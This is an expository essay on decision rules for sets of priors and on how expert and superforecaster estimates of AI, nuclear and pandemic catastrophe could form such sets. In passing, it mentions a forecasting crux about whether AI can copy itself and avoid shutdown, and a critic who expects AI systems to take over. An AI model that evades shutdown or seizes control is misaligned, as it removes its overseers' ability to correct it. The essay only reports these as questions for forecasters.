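# Building sets of probabilities for existential risk from expert disagreement

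## What is a set of priors, and why does its construction matter?

A set of priors is a collection of probability distributions that a decision maker uses in place of a single one. In standard decision theory, a person facing an uncertain choice holds one prior, a complete probability distribution over the possible outcomes before further evidence arrives. The person then picks the option with the highest expected utility, the average of the utilities of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A credence is the probability that someone assigns to a single event, such as a nuclear war before 2050. Since the 1950s, economists, statisticians and philosophers have proposed rules for people who cannot settle on one prior and treat several as admissible.

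Existential risks are an obvious place to apply such rules, because there is no record of past human extinctions from which to estimate a frequency, and specialists in artificial intelligence, pandemics and nuclear weapons disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. But anyone who applies one must first construct the set of priors, and making the set wider or narrower can reverse the decision.

### Risk and ambiguity

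Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, asked people to imagine two urns, each holding 100 balls, every one red or black. One urn holds 50 of each colour, and the other holds a mix unknown to the player. The player bets on a colour and wins 100 dollars if a ball of that colour is drawn. Most of the people Ellsberg asked did not care which colour they bet on, but for either colour they preferred to draw from the 50-50 urn.

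No single credence can account for this. Let q be the player's credence that a ball from the unknown urn is red. If the player would rather bet on red from the known urn, q must be below one half. If the player would also rather bet on black from the known urn, 1 − q must be below one half, so q must be above one half. Ellsberg tried the choice on several leading theorists. Some of them kept to the pattern after reflection, including Leonard Savage, even though it violates his axioms for rational choice. Many people still preferred to bet on red from the known urn when it held only 49 red balls.

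Decision theorists now use "risk" for cases where the probabilities are known and "ambiguity" for cases where it is uncertain which probabilities are right. Ellsberg expected ambiguity where information is scanty, unreliable or conflicting, and where "expressed expectations of different individuals differ widely". Forecasts of existential catastrophe meet most of these conditions.

Gilboa and Marinacci (2011) say in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* that most real decisions lack the symmetry of the unknown urn, where a defender of single priors can argue that each colour deserves 50% because nothing favours red over black. Someone who knows nothing definite about the climate cannot give 50% to a warming of at least four degrees within ten years just because it will either happen or not, since the same argument would give 50% to a warming of at least five. Human extinction and human survival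 are not symmetrical either. In such cases, Gilboa and Marinacci argue, people have too much information to treat the possibilities as equally likely and too little to single out one distribution.

### Two rules for choosing with a set

The best-known rule is maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler put on an axiomatic footing in 1989. Write C for the set of priors, P for any one prior in it, u for utility and f for an option. The rule gives each option the value

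V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)],

where E_P is the expectation under the prior P, and it selects the option with the highest V. The decision maker works out the expected utility of an option under every admissible prior, keeps the lowest figure, and compares options by those lowest figures.

Alpha-maxmin softens this by giving some weight to the best case:

V(f) = α × min over P in C of E_P[u(f)] + (1 − α) × max over P in C of E_P[u(f)].

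The parameter α, between 0 and 1, measures pessimism. At α = 1 the formula reduces to maxmin, and at α = 0 it uses only the most favourable prior.

An event's lower probability is the smallest probability that any prior in the set gives it, and its upper probability is the largest. Suppose a player's set gives red from the unknown urn a lower probability of 40% and an upper probability of 60%. Under maxmin, a bet on red is worth 40% of the prize. A bet on black is also worth 40%, because black has a probability of only 40% when red's is 60%. Both bets are worth less than a bet on the known urn, which is worth 50%, and this matches the pattern Ellsberg found. Ilut and Schneider (2022) point out in *Modeling Uncertainty as Ambiguity* that even a very small set produces choices that expected utility cannot.

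Maxmin can also recommend an option that no admissible prior would rank first. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares six gambles on a coin whose chance of heads lies between 28% and 70%. One pays 2.35 whatever happens. Another pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, so its expected value ranges from 2.28 to 2.70. Maxmin picks the sure 2.35, because the second gamble's worst case is 2.28 and those of the other four are lower still. But under every probability from 28% to 70%, some other gamble has a higher expected value than 2.35. Whether this counts against the rule is disputed, but it shows that following maxmin can differ from deferring to the most pessimistic expert.

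### A threshold for action

Most of the decisions at issue are basically choices about whether to adopt a measure that costs c and cuts the probability of a catastrophe by a fraction r, from p to (1 − r)p. The catastrophe would cause a loss L. We define utility as minus the sum of cost and loss, and treat c, r and L as known.

Without the measure the expected loss is pL. With it the expected loss is c + (1 − r)pL. An expected-utility maximiser therefore acts if

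c + (1 − r)pL < pL,

which simplifies to c < rpL, or

p > c/(rL).

A maxmin decision maker evaluates each option by its worst prior. Both expected losses rise with p (or, if r = 1, the second stays constant), so the worst prior for both is the one with the upper probability, p_max. Replacing p with p_max in the same algebra gives the condition p_max > c/(rL), which does not depend on the lower probability.

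Suppose, for illustration, that the measure costs 10 billion dollars and cuts the probability by a tenth, and that the loss would be 10 trillion dollars. The threshold c/(rL) is then 1%. Suppose also that the admissible probabilities run from 0.1% to 5%.

| Probability of catastrophe | Expected loss without the measure (billion dollars) | Expected loss with the measure (billion dollars) |
|---|---|---|
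| 0.1% | 10 | 19 |
| 1% | 100 | 100 |
| 5% | 500 | 460 |

Someone with a single credence of 0.5% declines, since the measure would save 5 billion in expectation and cost 10 billion. The maxmin decision maker compares 500 billion with 460 billion and acts. Adding another expert's estimate of 20% to the set doesn't change the decision, but it raises the most the decision maker would pay from 50 billion to 200 billion. Narrowing the set to between 0.1% and 0.8% reverses the decision. A vacuous set, which allows every probability from 0 to 1, has an upper probability of 1 whatever the evidence, so the decision maker would pay up to a trillion dollars for the measure.

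Alpha-maxmin brings the lower probability, p_min, back in. The condition becomes

α × p_max + (1 − α) × p_min > c/(rL).

With the range from 0.1% to 5%, the decision maker acts if α is above roughly 0.18. Lowering the bottom of the range from 0.1% to 0.01% barely changes the sum, because both values are close to zero.

Gilboa and Marinacci also survey a rule from the economist Truman Bewley, under which one option ranks above another only if it is better under every prior in the set. If neither option is, the decision maker may keep the status quo. The decision to spend therefore depends on the lower probability: the measure must be worth its cost even at 0.1%, and it is not. So with the same set of priors, one cautious person spends 10 billion dollars and another, following Bewley's rule, spends nothing.

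Under maxmin, which end of the probability range matters depends on who stands to lose. In an example from Ilut and Schneider, a person whom rising seas would harm values insurance as if a large rise were likely, while a person who would gain from the rise behaves as if it were unlikely. A measure that lowers one risk and raises another can expose a single decision maker in both directions. Suppose that two kinds of catastrophe are mutually exclusive and carry the same loss, and that every admissible prior puts their combined probability at 6%. The priors differ only in the probability p of the first kind, which ranges from 1% to 5%. A measure would halve the probability of the first kind and raise that of the second by half. Ignoring the measure's cost, the total probability is 6% without it under every prior. With it, the total is p/2 + 1.5 × (6% − p), or 9% − p, which is 4% if p is 5%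 and 8% if p is 1%. Maxmin rejects the measure because the total rises to 8% under the prior that gives the first catastrophe its lowest probability.

The result depends on the link between the two risks. If the set consisted of two separate intervals, 1% to 5% for each catastrophe in any combination, the worst prior would put both at 5%. The total would be 10% with or without the measure, so the decision would depend only on the measure's cost. A decision maker facing several risks therefore needs a joint set, meaning a set of distributions over all the outcomes together, because a list of intervals leaves out the connections between the risks.

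### Preferences or evidence

The 1989 theorem shows that a person whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if by maxmin over a set of priors, and that only one closed, convex set fits those choices. The axioms require, among other things, that the person can rank all options consistently, that mixing two options with the same sure prospect never changes their order, and that hedging between two equally good options never makes matters worse. They do not ensure that the set is sensible, so the theorem does not settle which set to use. For example, a person who gave an asteroid strike next year a probability range of 30% to 90% could satisfy every axiom.

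The set in the theorem summarizes preferences, and Gilboa and Marinacci stress that it reflects both information and taste. Someone may know only that a probability lies in a wide range and still choose according to a narrower one, because ambiguity does not trouble them much. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, concludes that the set behind a person's choices can overstate or understate the ambiguity in that person's beliefs. In the running example, suppose the evidence leaves 0.1% to 5% open and the decision maker follows alpha-maxmin with α = 0.75. When the catastrophe would bring a loss, the effective probability is 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 0.1%, or about 3.8%. On a bet that pays out if the catastrophe happens, the weights are swapped and the effective probability is about 1.3%. A pure maxmin decision maker with a set from 1.3% to 3.8% would make the same choices, so nobody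 could recover the original range from those choices.

For existential risk, it is more useful to treat the set as a summary of the evidence, containing the priors that remain reasonable given what is known. Economists who model markets can instead infer a set from behaviour, and Ilut and Schneider note that a fairly small set often fits what people will pay for insurance. That method is of little help here, because choosing a set to match what governments now spend on preventing pandemics would assume that the current budget is right, which is the question to be answered.

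The evidential reading also has difficulties. Nehring distinguishes reasonable priors from those the data strictly permit, since hunches and common sense usually narrow the range well beyond what the data imply. In Nehring's view, suspending judgment between priors requires serious doubt, not just a lack of proof. Nehring also concedes that reasonableness comes in degrees, whereas a set either includes a prior or excludes it. Maxmin looks harsher on this reading too. If the set already reflects a person's tolerance for ambiguity, choosing by its worst member merely describes what that person does. If it reflects evidence alone, Gilboa and Marinacci observe, choosing this way can seem almost paranoid. This is one motive for alternatives such as the smooth ambiguity model, which weights the priors instead of keeping only the worst. It also means that whoever builds the set should not widen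 it for safety's sake, because the decision rule already adds caution and widening the set would count it twice.

### Which outcome, and where the set comes from

A range of probabilities means little until the event and the period are specified. Extinction is the death of every human being. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse without recovery, though studies define this category differently. In the forecasting studies, a global catastrophe is an event in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. A pandemic that killed a billion people could be a global catastrophe without being an existential one, and a permanent worldwide tyranny could be existential with far fewer deaths. The probability of extinction therefore cannot exceed that of existential catastrophe over the same period,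 but the probability of existential catastrophe could be higher or lower than that of global catastrophe. The loss L also differs between outcomes, so a range for one outcome cannot be used for another.

Even where data are plentiful, competent sources can disagree. Gilboa and Marinacci describe a 70-year-old smoker who checks five medical websites for his risk of heart disease over the next ten years and gets answers from 25% to 53%. People do not seem to treat such disagreement like a lottery with known odds. In *Ellsberg re-revisited*, Berger and Bosetti offered bets on urns to students and to policy makers at the 2015 United Nations climate conference. For one urn, a fair coin decided whether all the balls were red or all were black, and most subjects treated it like an urn with 50 of each. For another, subjects knew only that one expert had reported all red and a second had reported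 all black, and most did not treat it as an even chance. The experiment does not establish whether people are right to react to conflicting experts this way.

A set of priors for an existential risk can be built in several ways. The most direct is to use the range of credences among experts and forecasters. This is often extended to the convex hull, the smallest set that contains their distributions and every weighted average of them. Experts can also state lower and upper probabilities themselves, or use words such as "unlikely" that a published scale defines as numerical intervals. A collection of models can supply one distribution each. Or an analyst can break the path to catastrophe into steps, estimate a probability range for each, and multiply the ranges.

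## How far apart are the forecasts of catastrophe?

Median forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2100 range from about one in a thousand to one in five, depending on the group asked and the outcome. Individual forecasts vary far more. Most of the figures come from a few surveys and one forecasting tournament, and anyone turning them into a set of priors has to know what each one measures.

### Forecasts from 2026

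The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month to track their quantified beliefs about AI (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The experts include computer scientists and economists, and the superforecasters are generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-run forecasts. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), almost 350 experts, 60 superforecasters and around 1,400 members of the public took part in the first surveys.

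*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports how likely the Forecasting Research Institute's panel thinks AI is to cause a global catastrophe, with the usual threshold of over 10% of humanity dead within five years. The panel answered in its ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, and its forecasts depend on how fast AI progresses up to 2030. If progress is slow and AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert puts the probability of a catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, the probabilities are 1%, 5% and 10%.

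The 2% and 10% figures are medians from one panel under different assumptions about AI progress, so they don't show the range of expert opinion. An expert who accepts both figures, thinks the two scenarios equally likely and ignores anything in between has an overall probability of 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6%. This is a single credence, and a range appears only if the chance of rapid progress is itself uncertain. If that chance could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, the overall probability runs from 3.6% to 8.4%.

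The same panel gave far higher probabilities to a much milder outcome, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert put this at 62%. The median superforecaster put it at 70%, although superforecasters have a reputation as the sceptics in this debate.

People who work on existential risk are more pessimistic about the worst outcomes. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 people who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half lay between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

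Most attendees had already decided that these risks were worth a career, which helps explain the high figures. The question also covered every cause, not only AI, and respondents understood "disempowerment" differently. One respondent put extinction below 10% and attributed most of the remaining risk to a loss of control that might not make the future bad. Another counted an outcome as disempowerment only if few or no human values survived. Some of the gap between 5% and 95% therefore comes from disagreement about what the words mean.

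MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, reports high probabilities because it sets a low threshold for "catastrophic". A catastrophic outcome could be a million deaths, 100 billion dollars of damage or the collapse of democratic norms. The study consulted 272 experts by the Delphi method, in which panellists typically answer in rounds and can revise after seeing the group's earlier answers. On average, the experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if governments and companies add no new safeguards. Even with what the study calls pragmatic mitigations, all 24 stayed above 5%. A million deaths is roughly 0.01% of the world's population, so these figures are almost no guide to the probability of an event that kills 10%. They are also means, which a few very high answers can pull up.

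AI researchers fall somewhere in the middle. A team at the research organisation AI Impacts surveyed them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the organisation's *FAQ* on the method. In 2023 the team questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading venues. The median answer was about 5% for extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction, according to AlexChalk's (2025) summary in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* Newspapers reported this as a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised that headline. The headline is too specific because "extremely bad" outcomes include more than extinction.

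Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the respondents to a newer survey favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development. These policy preferences can't be used to bound a set of priors, because one person might want a pause at a risk of 1% and another only at 30%.

### The 2022 tournament

The most detailed data are older and come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 169 people forecast risks from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and other sources. Over four stages they refined their forecasts in teams and explained their reasoning, with prizes for good explanations. Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100, so for long-run questions the organisers used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters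 also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer and scored better the closer they came.

Accounts of the group sizes conflict. Rose Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, gives totals of 80 superforecasters and 89 experts but lists AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters, so the two totals are probably swapped. Only 29 or 30 of the experts specialised in AI, so the often-quoted expert figures for AI come from about 30 people. The table gives the group medians.

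| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Nuclear catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.50% | 1.83% | 4% |
| Nuclear extinction, superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |

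"Catastrophe" has the same 10% threshold as in the 2026 panel, and "extinction" includes any fall in the human population below 5,000. The organisers kept the pathogen questions out of the tournament and asked them in a one-off survey afterwards, because their funders worried about spreading dangerous information. In that survey, the median superforecaster gave engineered pathogens a 0.8% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.01% chance of causing extinction. For natural pathogens the figures were 1% and 0.0018%.

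The size of the disagreement between experts and superforecasters depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the two groups as furthest apart on AI, in percentage points, and closest on nuclear war. For extinction by 2100, the gap is 2.6 points on AI and less than half a point on nuclear war, where the experts' median was only 0.55%. The ratios are nearly the same, since the experts' figure is about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear war. The gap in percentage points matters more for deciding how much to spend. If the loss and the effect of a measure are fixed, the amount worth paying rises in proportion to the probability, so a gap of 2.6 points changes that amount by more than five times as much as a gap of half a point.

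For all causes together, the median domain expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of extinction at 6%, compared with 9% and 1% for the median superforecaster. The superforecasters' medians for extinction from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and non-human causes such as asteroids add up to about 0.47%, less than half of their 1% total. They may have had other dangers in mind, but medians need not add up even when each person's own answers do. If three people each put 3% on a different risk and nothing on the other two, the median for each risk is zero, but the median total is 3%.

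A list of medians is therefore a poor basis for a joint set of probabilities. Building one requires each person's complete answers, especially because participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons.

### Why discussion did not close the gap

After four months of argument, both groups held about the same views as when they started. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this would be puzzling if the participants were weighing the evidence as ideal Bayesians, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, with little risk that events would soon prove them wrong. In support, they note that strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how high other people's forecasts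 of AI risk would be. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports no correlation between beliefs about long-run risk and accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers, so events since then have not favoured either side.

Different expectations about when advanced AI will arrive explain only part of the gap. In the survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 assuming that AI able to substitute fully for human labour exists by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median fell from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times, but the difference in percentage points grew.

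Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the institute tried again with 22 people whom it recruited because they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven domain experts who were concerned about AI. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

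The disagreement does not seem to come from misunderstanding, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The two sides also do not expect very different things in the next few years. The participants searched for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown. On average, learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

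The two groups differ mainly about the longer term. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans in most economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 (90% for the sceptics, 88% for the concerned). But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Rosenberg and colleagues found that different starting assumptions lay behind this gap. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the idea that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones.

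This suggests that waiting until 2030 would not narrow a set of priors by much. The length of the forecast matters more. When the participants considered the next thousand years and a broader group of severe harms, including a large fall in human well-being, the medians were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned. A set built from those two medians would be half as wide, in percentage points, as one built from the forecasts for 2100.

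### Four kinds of spread

People who say that experts "range from x to y" can mean at least four kinds of range, and the XPT shows how much these differ. They most often quote the range between group medians, which is 0.38% to 3% for extinction from AI by 2100.

The spread between individuals is far wider. A reanalysis of the same question, which pooled superforecasters and domain experts, put the 5th percentile of forecasts at about one in a million and the 95th at 37%. It left out seven people who answered exactly zero, and including them would put the lower end at or close to zero. Under maxmin, the upper end matters most. For the measure in the earlier example, which cuts the risk of a $10 trillion loss by a tenth, an upper probability of 3% justifies paying up to $30 billion, while 37% justifies up to $370 billion.

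Even percentiles exclude some experts. A set that covered every expert's credence would also have to include figures from outside surveys, such as the estimate of more than 10% in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026).

A confidence interval for a median looks like a range of opinion, but it measures sampling error, meaning how much the median might shift if the organisers had recruited another group of similar people. With n answers in order of size, the usual 95% interval runs between the percentiles

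50% ± 1.96 × 50%/√n.

For 88 superforecasters, this interval runs from roughly the 40th to the 60th percentile, so about four-fifths of the answers fall outside it. For the 2,778 researchers in the 2023 survey, it would run from the 48th to the 52nd. The interval keeps shrinking as more people answer, even if they disagree as much as ever. This is why the XPT's intervals for total extinction risk look so narrow. The superforecasters' upper bound is only about twice their lower bound. If such an interval were used as a set of priors, a large enough survey would make ambiguity disappear.

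One person's own uncertainty is different again. A 3% probability of extinction fully expresses a forecaster's uncertainty about whether it will happen, unless the forecaster also doubts the 3%. The XPT's intervals don't capture that doubt. Forecasts of dates show more clearly that people can agree closely on a central estimate while each remains very unsure of it. At the 2026 summit, respondents gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AI that can automate more than 90% of jobs, and the middle half of their answers fell between 2031 and 2036. Yet in January 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for the scenario *AI 2027*, gave an 80% interval of 2027 to 2195 for the arrival of superintelligence, a more advanced kind of AI.

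### Figures that cannot share an interval

The lowest median, 0.12% from the 2023 sceptics, and the highest, 25% from the 2026 summit, refer to different events, so they do not give the range of expert opinion. The 2023 project defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which yearly world output stays below a trillion dollars, or the population below a million, for at least a million years. Respondents at the summit could count a prosperous world in which humans had permanently lost control. One critic of the 2023 definition expects AI systems to take over but sees no reason why the economy would then collapse. They thought the definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes they expected from AI. A forecaster who shared this view and gave such a takeover a 20% chance could have reported 5% under the 2023 definition.

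Apparent agreement can also mislead. In 2022, AI experts gave a 12% probability of an AI catastrophe, which looks close to the 10% from the 2026 panel, but the 2026 figure is conditional on rapid progress while the 2022 figure is unconditional. Hadshar compares the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI with the philosopher Toby Ord's 10% for existential catastrophe, and cautions that Ord's estimate covers a strictly broader category and runs to 2120.

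A forecast for a broad outcome sets an upper limit on the probability of any narrower outcome within it. The summit respondents who answered 5% cannot consistently give extinction by 2100 a probability above 5%, although they could give it any smaller probability.

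## Does expert disagreement call for a set of probabilities or for an average?

Philosophers and decision theorists disagree about whether forecasts as far apart as 0.1% and 20% should go into a set of priors. A decision maker could instead treat the forecasts as evidence, combine them into one credence and maximise expected utility. Averaging is the simplest way to combine them, though Bayesians don't particularly favour it over other methods.

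### Combining forecasts into one credence

A Bayesian decision maker treats an expert's forecast as evidence. They estimate how likely the expert would be to report a probability of 3%, for example, if the catastrophe were going to happen and if it were not, and then apply Bayes' theorem. Stewart and Ojea Quintana, in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*, note that an outsider who thinks some experts are less informed than others should account for that in these likelihoods.

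Hardly anyone can supply such likelihoods, so people look for shortcuts. *A new heuristic to update on the credences of others*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes multiplying your own odds by the odds of everyone you are learning from, which matches Bayesian updating under certain technical assumptions. Suppose a decision maker gives extinction from AI a probability of 0.38%, the superforecasters' median in the 2022 tournament, and then meets an expert who says 3%. Multiplying their odds, about 0.0038 and 0.031, lowers the decision maker's probability to 0.012%, even though the expert's estimate was higher.

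Multiplying the raw odds would be correct if the expert had started from even odds and then found separate evidence strong enough to bring the figure down to 3%. If both people had started from 1%, the expert's evidence would have roughly tripled the odds, and the decision maker's would have cut them by about 60%. Combining the two, if they are independent, gives about 1.2%, and a plain average gives 1.7%. If a measure is worth taking only when the risk exceeds 1%, the decision maker would decline it after multiplying the raw odds but take it under either of the other two methods. To get a single number, a Bayesian has to make precise assumptions about where the experts started and how much of their evidence overlaps.

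The classic reason for using a single probability distribution is Savage's theorem, which shows that anyone who obeys certain axioms of choice acts as if maximising expected utility with one. But the axioms do not determine which distribution to adopt. Gilboa and Marinacci report the complaint that good reasons for a particular number should lead other people to share it, and that a number without good reasons is a poor basis for an important decision. So8res, a writer on LessWrong, gives the usual Bayesian answer that people eventually have to act, and must then use the most accurate credence available, however uncomfortable it feels.

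### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, goes further and argues that a perfectly rational person always has precise credences. Take any proposition H, such as rain tomorrow. With bet A, you lose 10 dollars if H is true and win 15 if it is false. With bet B, you win 15 dollars if H is true and lose 10 if it is false. Someone offers you A and, right after you decide whether to take it, offers you B. You know all this in advance, your opinion about H stays the same throughout, and you care only about money.

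Taking both bets earns 5 dollars whether or not H is true, so refusing both is a mistake. Someone with a single credence in H would always accept at least one, because A is worth taking if the probability of H is below 60% and B is worth taking if it is above 40%. But if your credence is the whole range from 10% to 80%, you could refuse both, because the worst-case expected value is minus 5 dollars for A alone and minus 7.50 dollars for B alone.

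The same problem can arise with catastrophes. In the earlier example, two mutually exclusive catastrophes have a combined probability of 6%, and the first has a probability between 1% and 5%. One measure halves the first risk and raises the second by 40%, and another does the reverse. In its worst case, each measure alone raises the total from 6% to 7.5%, so an agency that judged each separately by maxmin would reject both. But if their effects add up, the two together cut both risks by a tenth, and the total falls to 5.4% under every prior.

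Elga considers several repairs. One is to bet according to the midpoint of the range, here 45%, so that a ticket paying 100 dollars if H is true is worth 45 dollars. But evidence too thin to justify a credence of exactly 45% is also too thin to justify a price of exactly 45 dollars. Another repair is to let each choice narrow the range, so that a person who refuses A becomes confident enough of H to accept B. But then someone who puts on a raincoat must become more confident of rain, though the choice of coat is no evidence about the weather. A third is to forbid refusing both bets in sequence while allowing each refusal on its own. Whether you may refuse B would then depend on whether anyone had offered you A earlier, even though the money now at stake is the same.

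The argument does not defeat maxmin. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that a maxmin agent who looks ahead takes both bets. If the agent accepted A, it would also accept B, since that turns a possible loss into a sure gain of 5 dollars. If it refused A, it would also refuse B and end up with nothing. The agent therefore accepts A. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, had objected that Elga's case bears only on one of the more permissive rules, which allows an option if at least one prior in the set ranks it first. Even there, Chandler argues, the calculation values each bet as if the other did not exist. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also argue that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise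 credences*, agrees that an acceptable rule solves Elga's puzzle, but constructs a more elaborate puzzle that is harder to solve.

Looking ahead works only if one decision maker knows which choices are coming. A government whose departments approve measures separately, without knowing what will come up next year, can still fall into the trap. Maxmin also sometimes requires a person to pay to avoid relevant information, as Elga notes in the errata. That seems a bad rule for a body that has to decide whether to fund research on the risks.

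Even if Elga were right, it would not follow that the credences of experts who disagree should be averaged. Elga allows that the same evidence might permit several different credences, as long as each is precise, so one expert at 0.1% and another at 20% could both be rational. Elga's thesis is also about perfectly rational agents, and he accepts that rules such as maxmin could guide those who fall short of that ideal, as every government presumably does.

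### The case for keeping the forecasts apart

In *Indeterminate Probability and Change of View* (2002), the philosopher Isaac Levi compares changing a prior fairly with changing an ordinary belief fairly. A person whose belief is seriously challenged can suspend judgment, investigate and then decide. Someone who must always hold exactly one prior has no such neutral position. Switching directly from a prior that gives 0.1% to one that gives 20% already assumes that the second is better. To leave the question open, the person has to treat both priors as permissible for calculating expected utilities until inquiry settles the matter.

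The argument assumes that logic and evidence do not single out one correct prior, and that suspending judgment makes sense for probabilities as it does for beliefs. The argument does not lead to a vacuous set. Levi rejects the sceptic's demand for maximal doubt in all circumstances, and thinks that some situations call for precise credences and others for a narrow or wide set.

James Joyce, another philosopher, bases the case on the quality of the evidence, calling imprecise credences "the proper response to unspecific evidence" (quoted by Elga). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of a coin. Learning that its chance of heads is two-thirds is specific evidence, whereas learning that the chance is somewhere between two-thirds and one is unspecific, even if it is certain. Joyce would represent a person's opinion by all the credence functions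 that the evidence does not exclude. Disagreement has no direct role in this. If competent people read the same evidence and arrive at 0.1% and 20%, that suggests the evidence excludes neither figure, but one of them may have reasoned badly.

Someone can accept Joyce's view without accepting maxmin. According to Benétreau-Dupin (2014) in *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles*, Joyce requires a person to prefer one action to another when it has higher expected utility under every function in the set. Like Bewley's rule, this condition does not oblige anyone to buy the 10-billion-dollar measure from the first section. But Joyce also holds that credences are rational because of their accuracy, and Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016) argue in *Scoring Imprecise Credences* that this cannot be combined with imprecise credences. Their reason is that imprecise credences have no strictly proper scoring rule, which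 is a rule that gives people their best expected score only if they report what they really think.

Elkin and Wheeler's *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities* starts from disagreement between experts, unlike the work of Levi and Joyce. In its example, two meteorologists have the same data and the same skill, but one gives rain tomorrow a probability of 40% and the other 55%. The first would pay up to 40 cents for a ticket worth one euro if it rains, and the second would pay up to 55. When they hear each other's forecasts, the second learns that 55 cents may be too much to pay for the ticket, and the first learns that 40 cents may be too little to sell it for. If both react cautiously, they will buy only at 40 cents or less and sell only at 55 or more, which amounts to a lower probability of 40% and an upper probability of 55%.

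Elkin and Wheeler also argue that averaging can destroy points on which the experts agree. Suppose the meteorologists disagree about a biased coin too, giving heads 20% and 60%, but agree that the coin has nothing to do with the weather. They then give heads and rain together probabilities of 8% and 33%, which average 20.5%. If the averaged distribution kept the coin and the weather independent, that figure would be 19%, the product of the averaged probabilities of heads (40%) and rain (47.5%). Instead, it gives rain a probability of about 51% after heads and 45% after tails, so if the two adopted it, they should be willing to pay to learn how the coin landed before forecasting the weather.

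A Bayesian can reply that the link is sometimes real, because heads is some evidence that the second meteorologist is the better forecaster. Elkin and Wheeler accept that discovering a disagreement can make one event relevant to another, and they exempt cases in which the experts themselves change their minds about whether the events are related. The exemption matters for catastrophes because the same people tended to give high forecasts for several risks in the 2022 tournament. A disaster of one kind might therefore reasonably raise confidence in their forecasts of the others.

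The proposal applies only to peers, meaning people with equal evidence, expertise and reasoning ability. Elkin and Wheeler accept that if nine peers agree and one does not, the outlier may do best to adopt the majority's view. Superforecasters and domain experts are hardly peers in this sense, since they differ in knowledge and training.

Stewart and Ojea Quintana defend sets as a way for a group to find common ground before a joint inquiry. If every member puts a risk at 0.1% or more, the set records that agreement. Adding people can only widen the set or leave it unchanged. Some critics see this as a flaw because they think more opinions should bring more precision. Stewart and Ojea Quintana answer that a larger group naturally has less in common and should gain precision by gathering evidence. This is a good answer for a panel about to start work, but it is weaker for a minister who has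 to decide this month and wants to use the forecasts as evidence about the risk.
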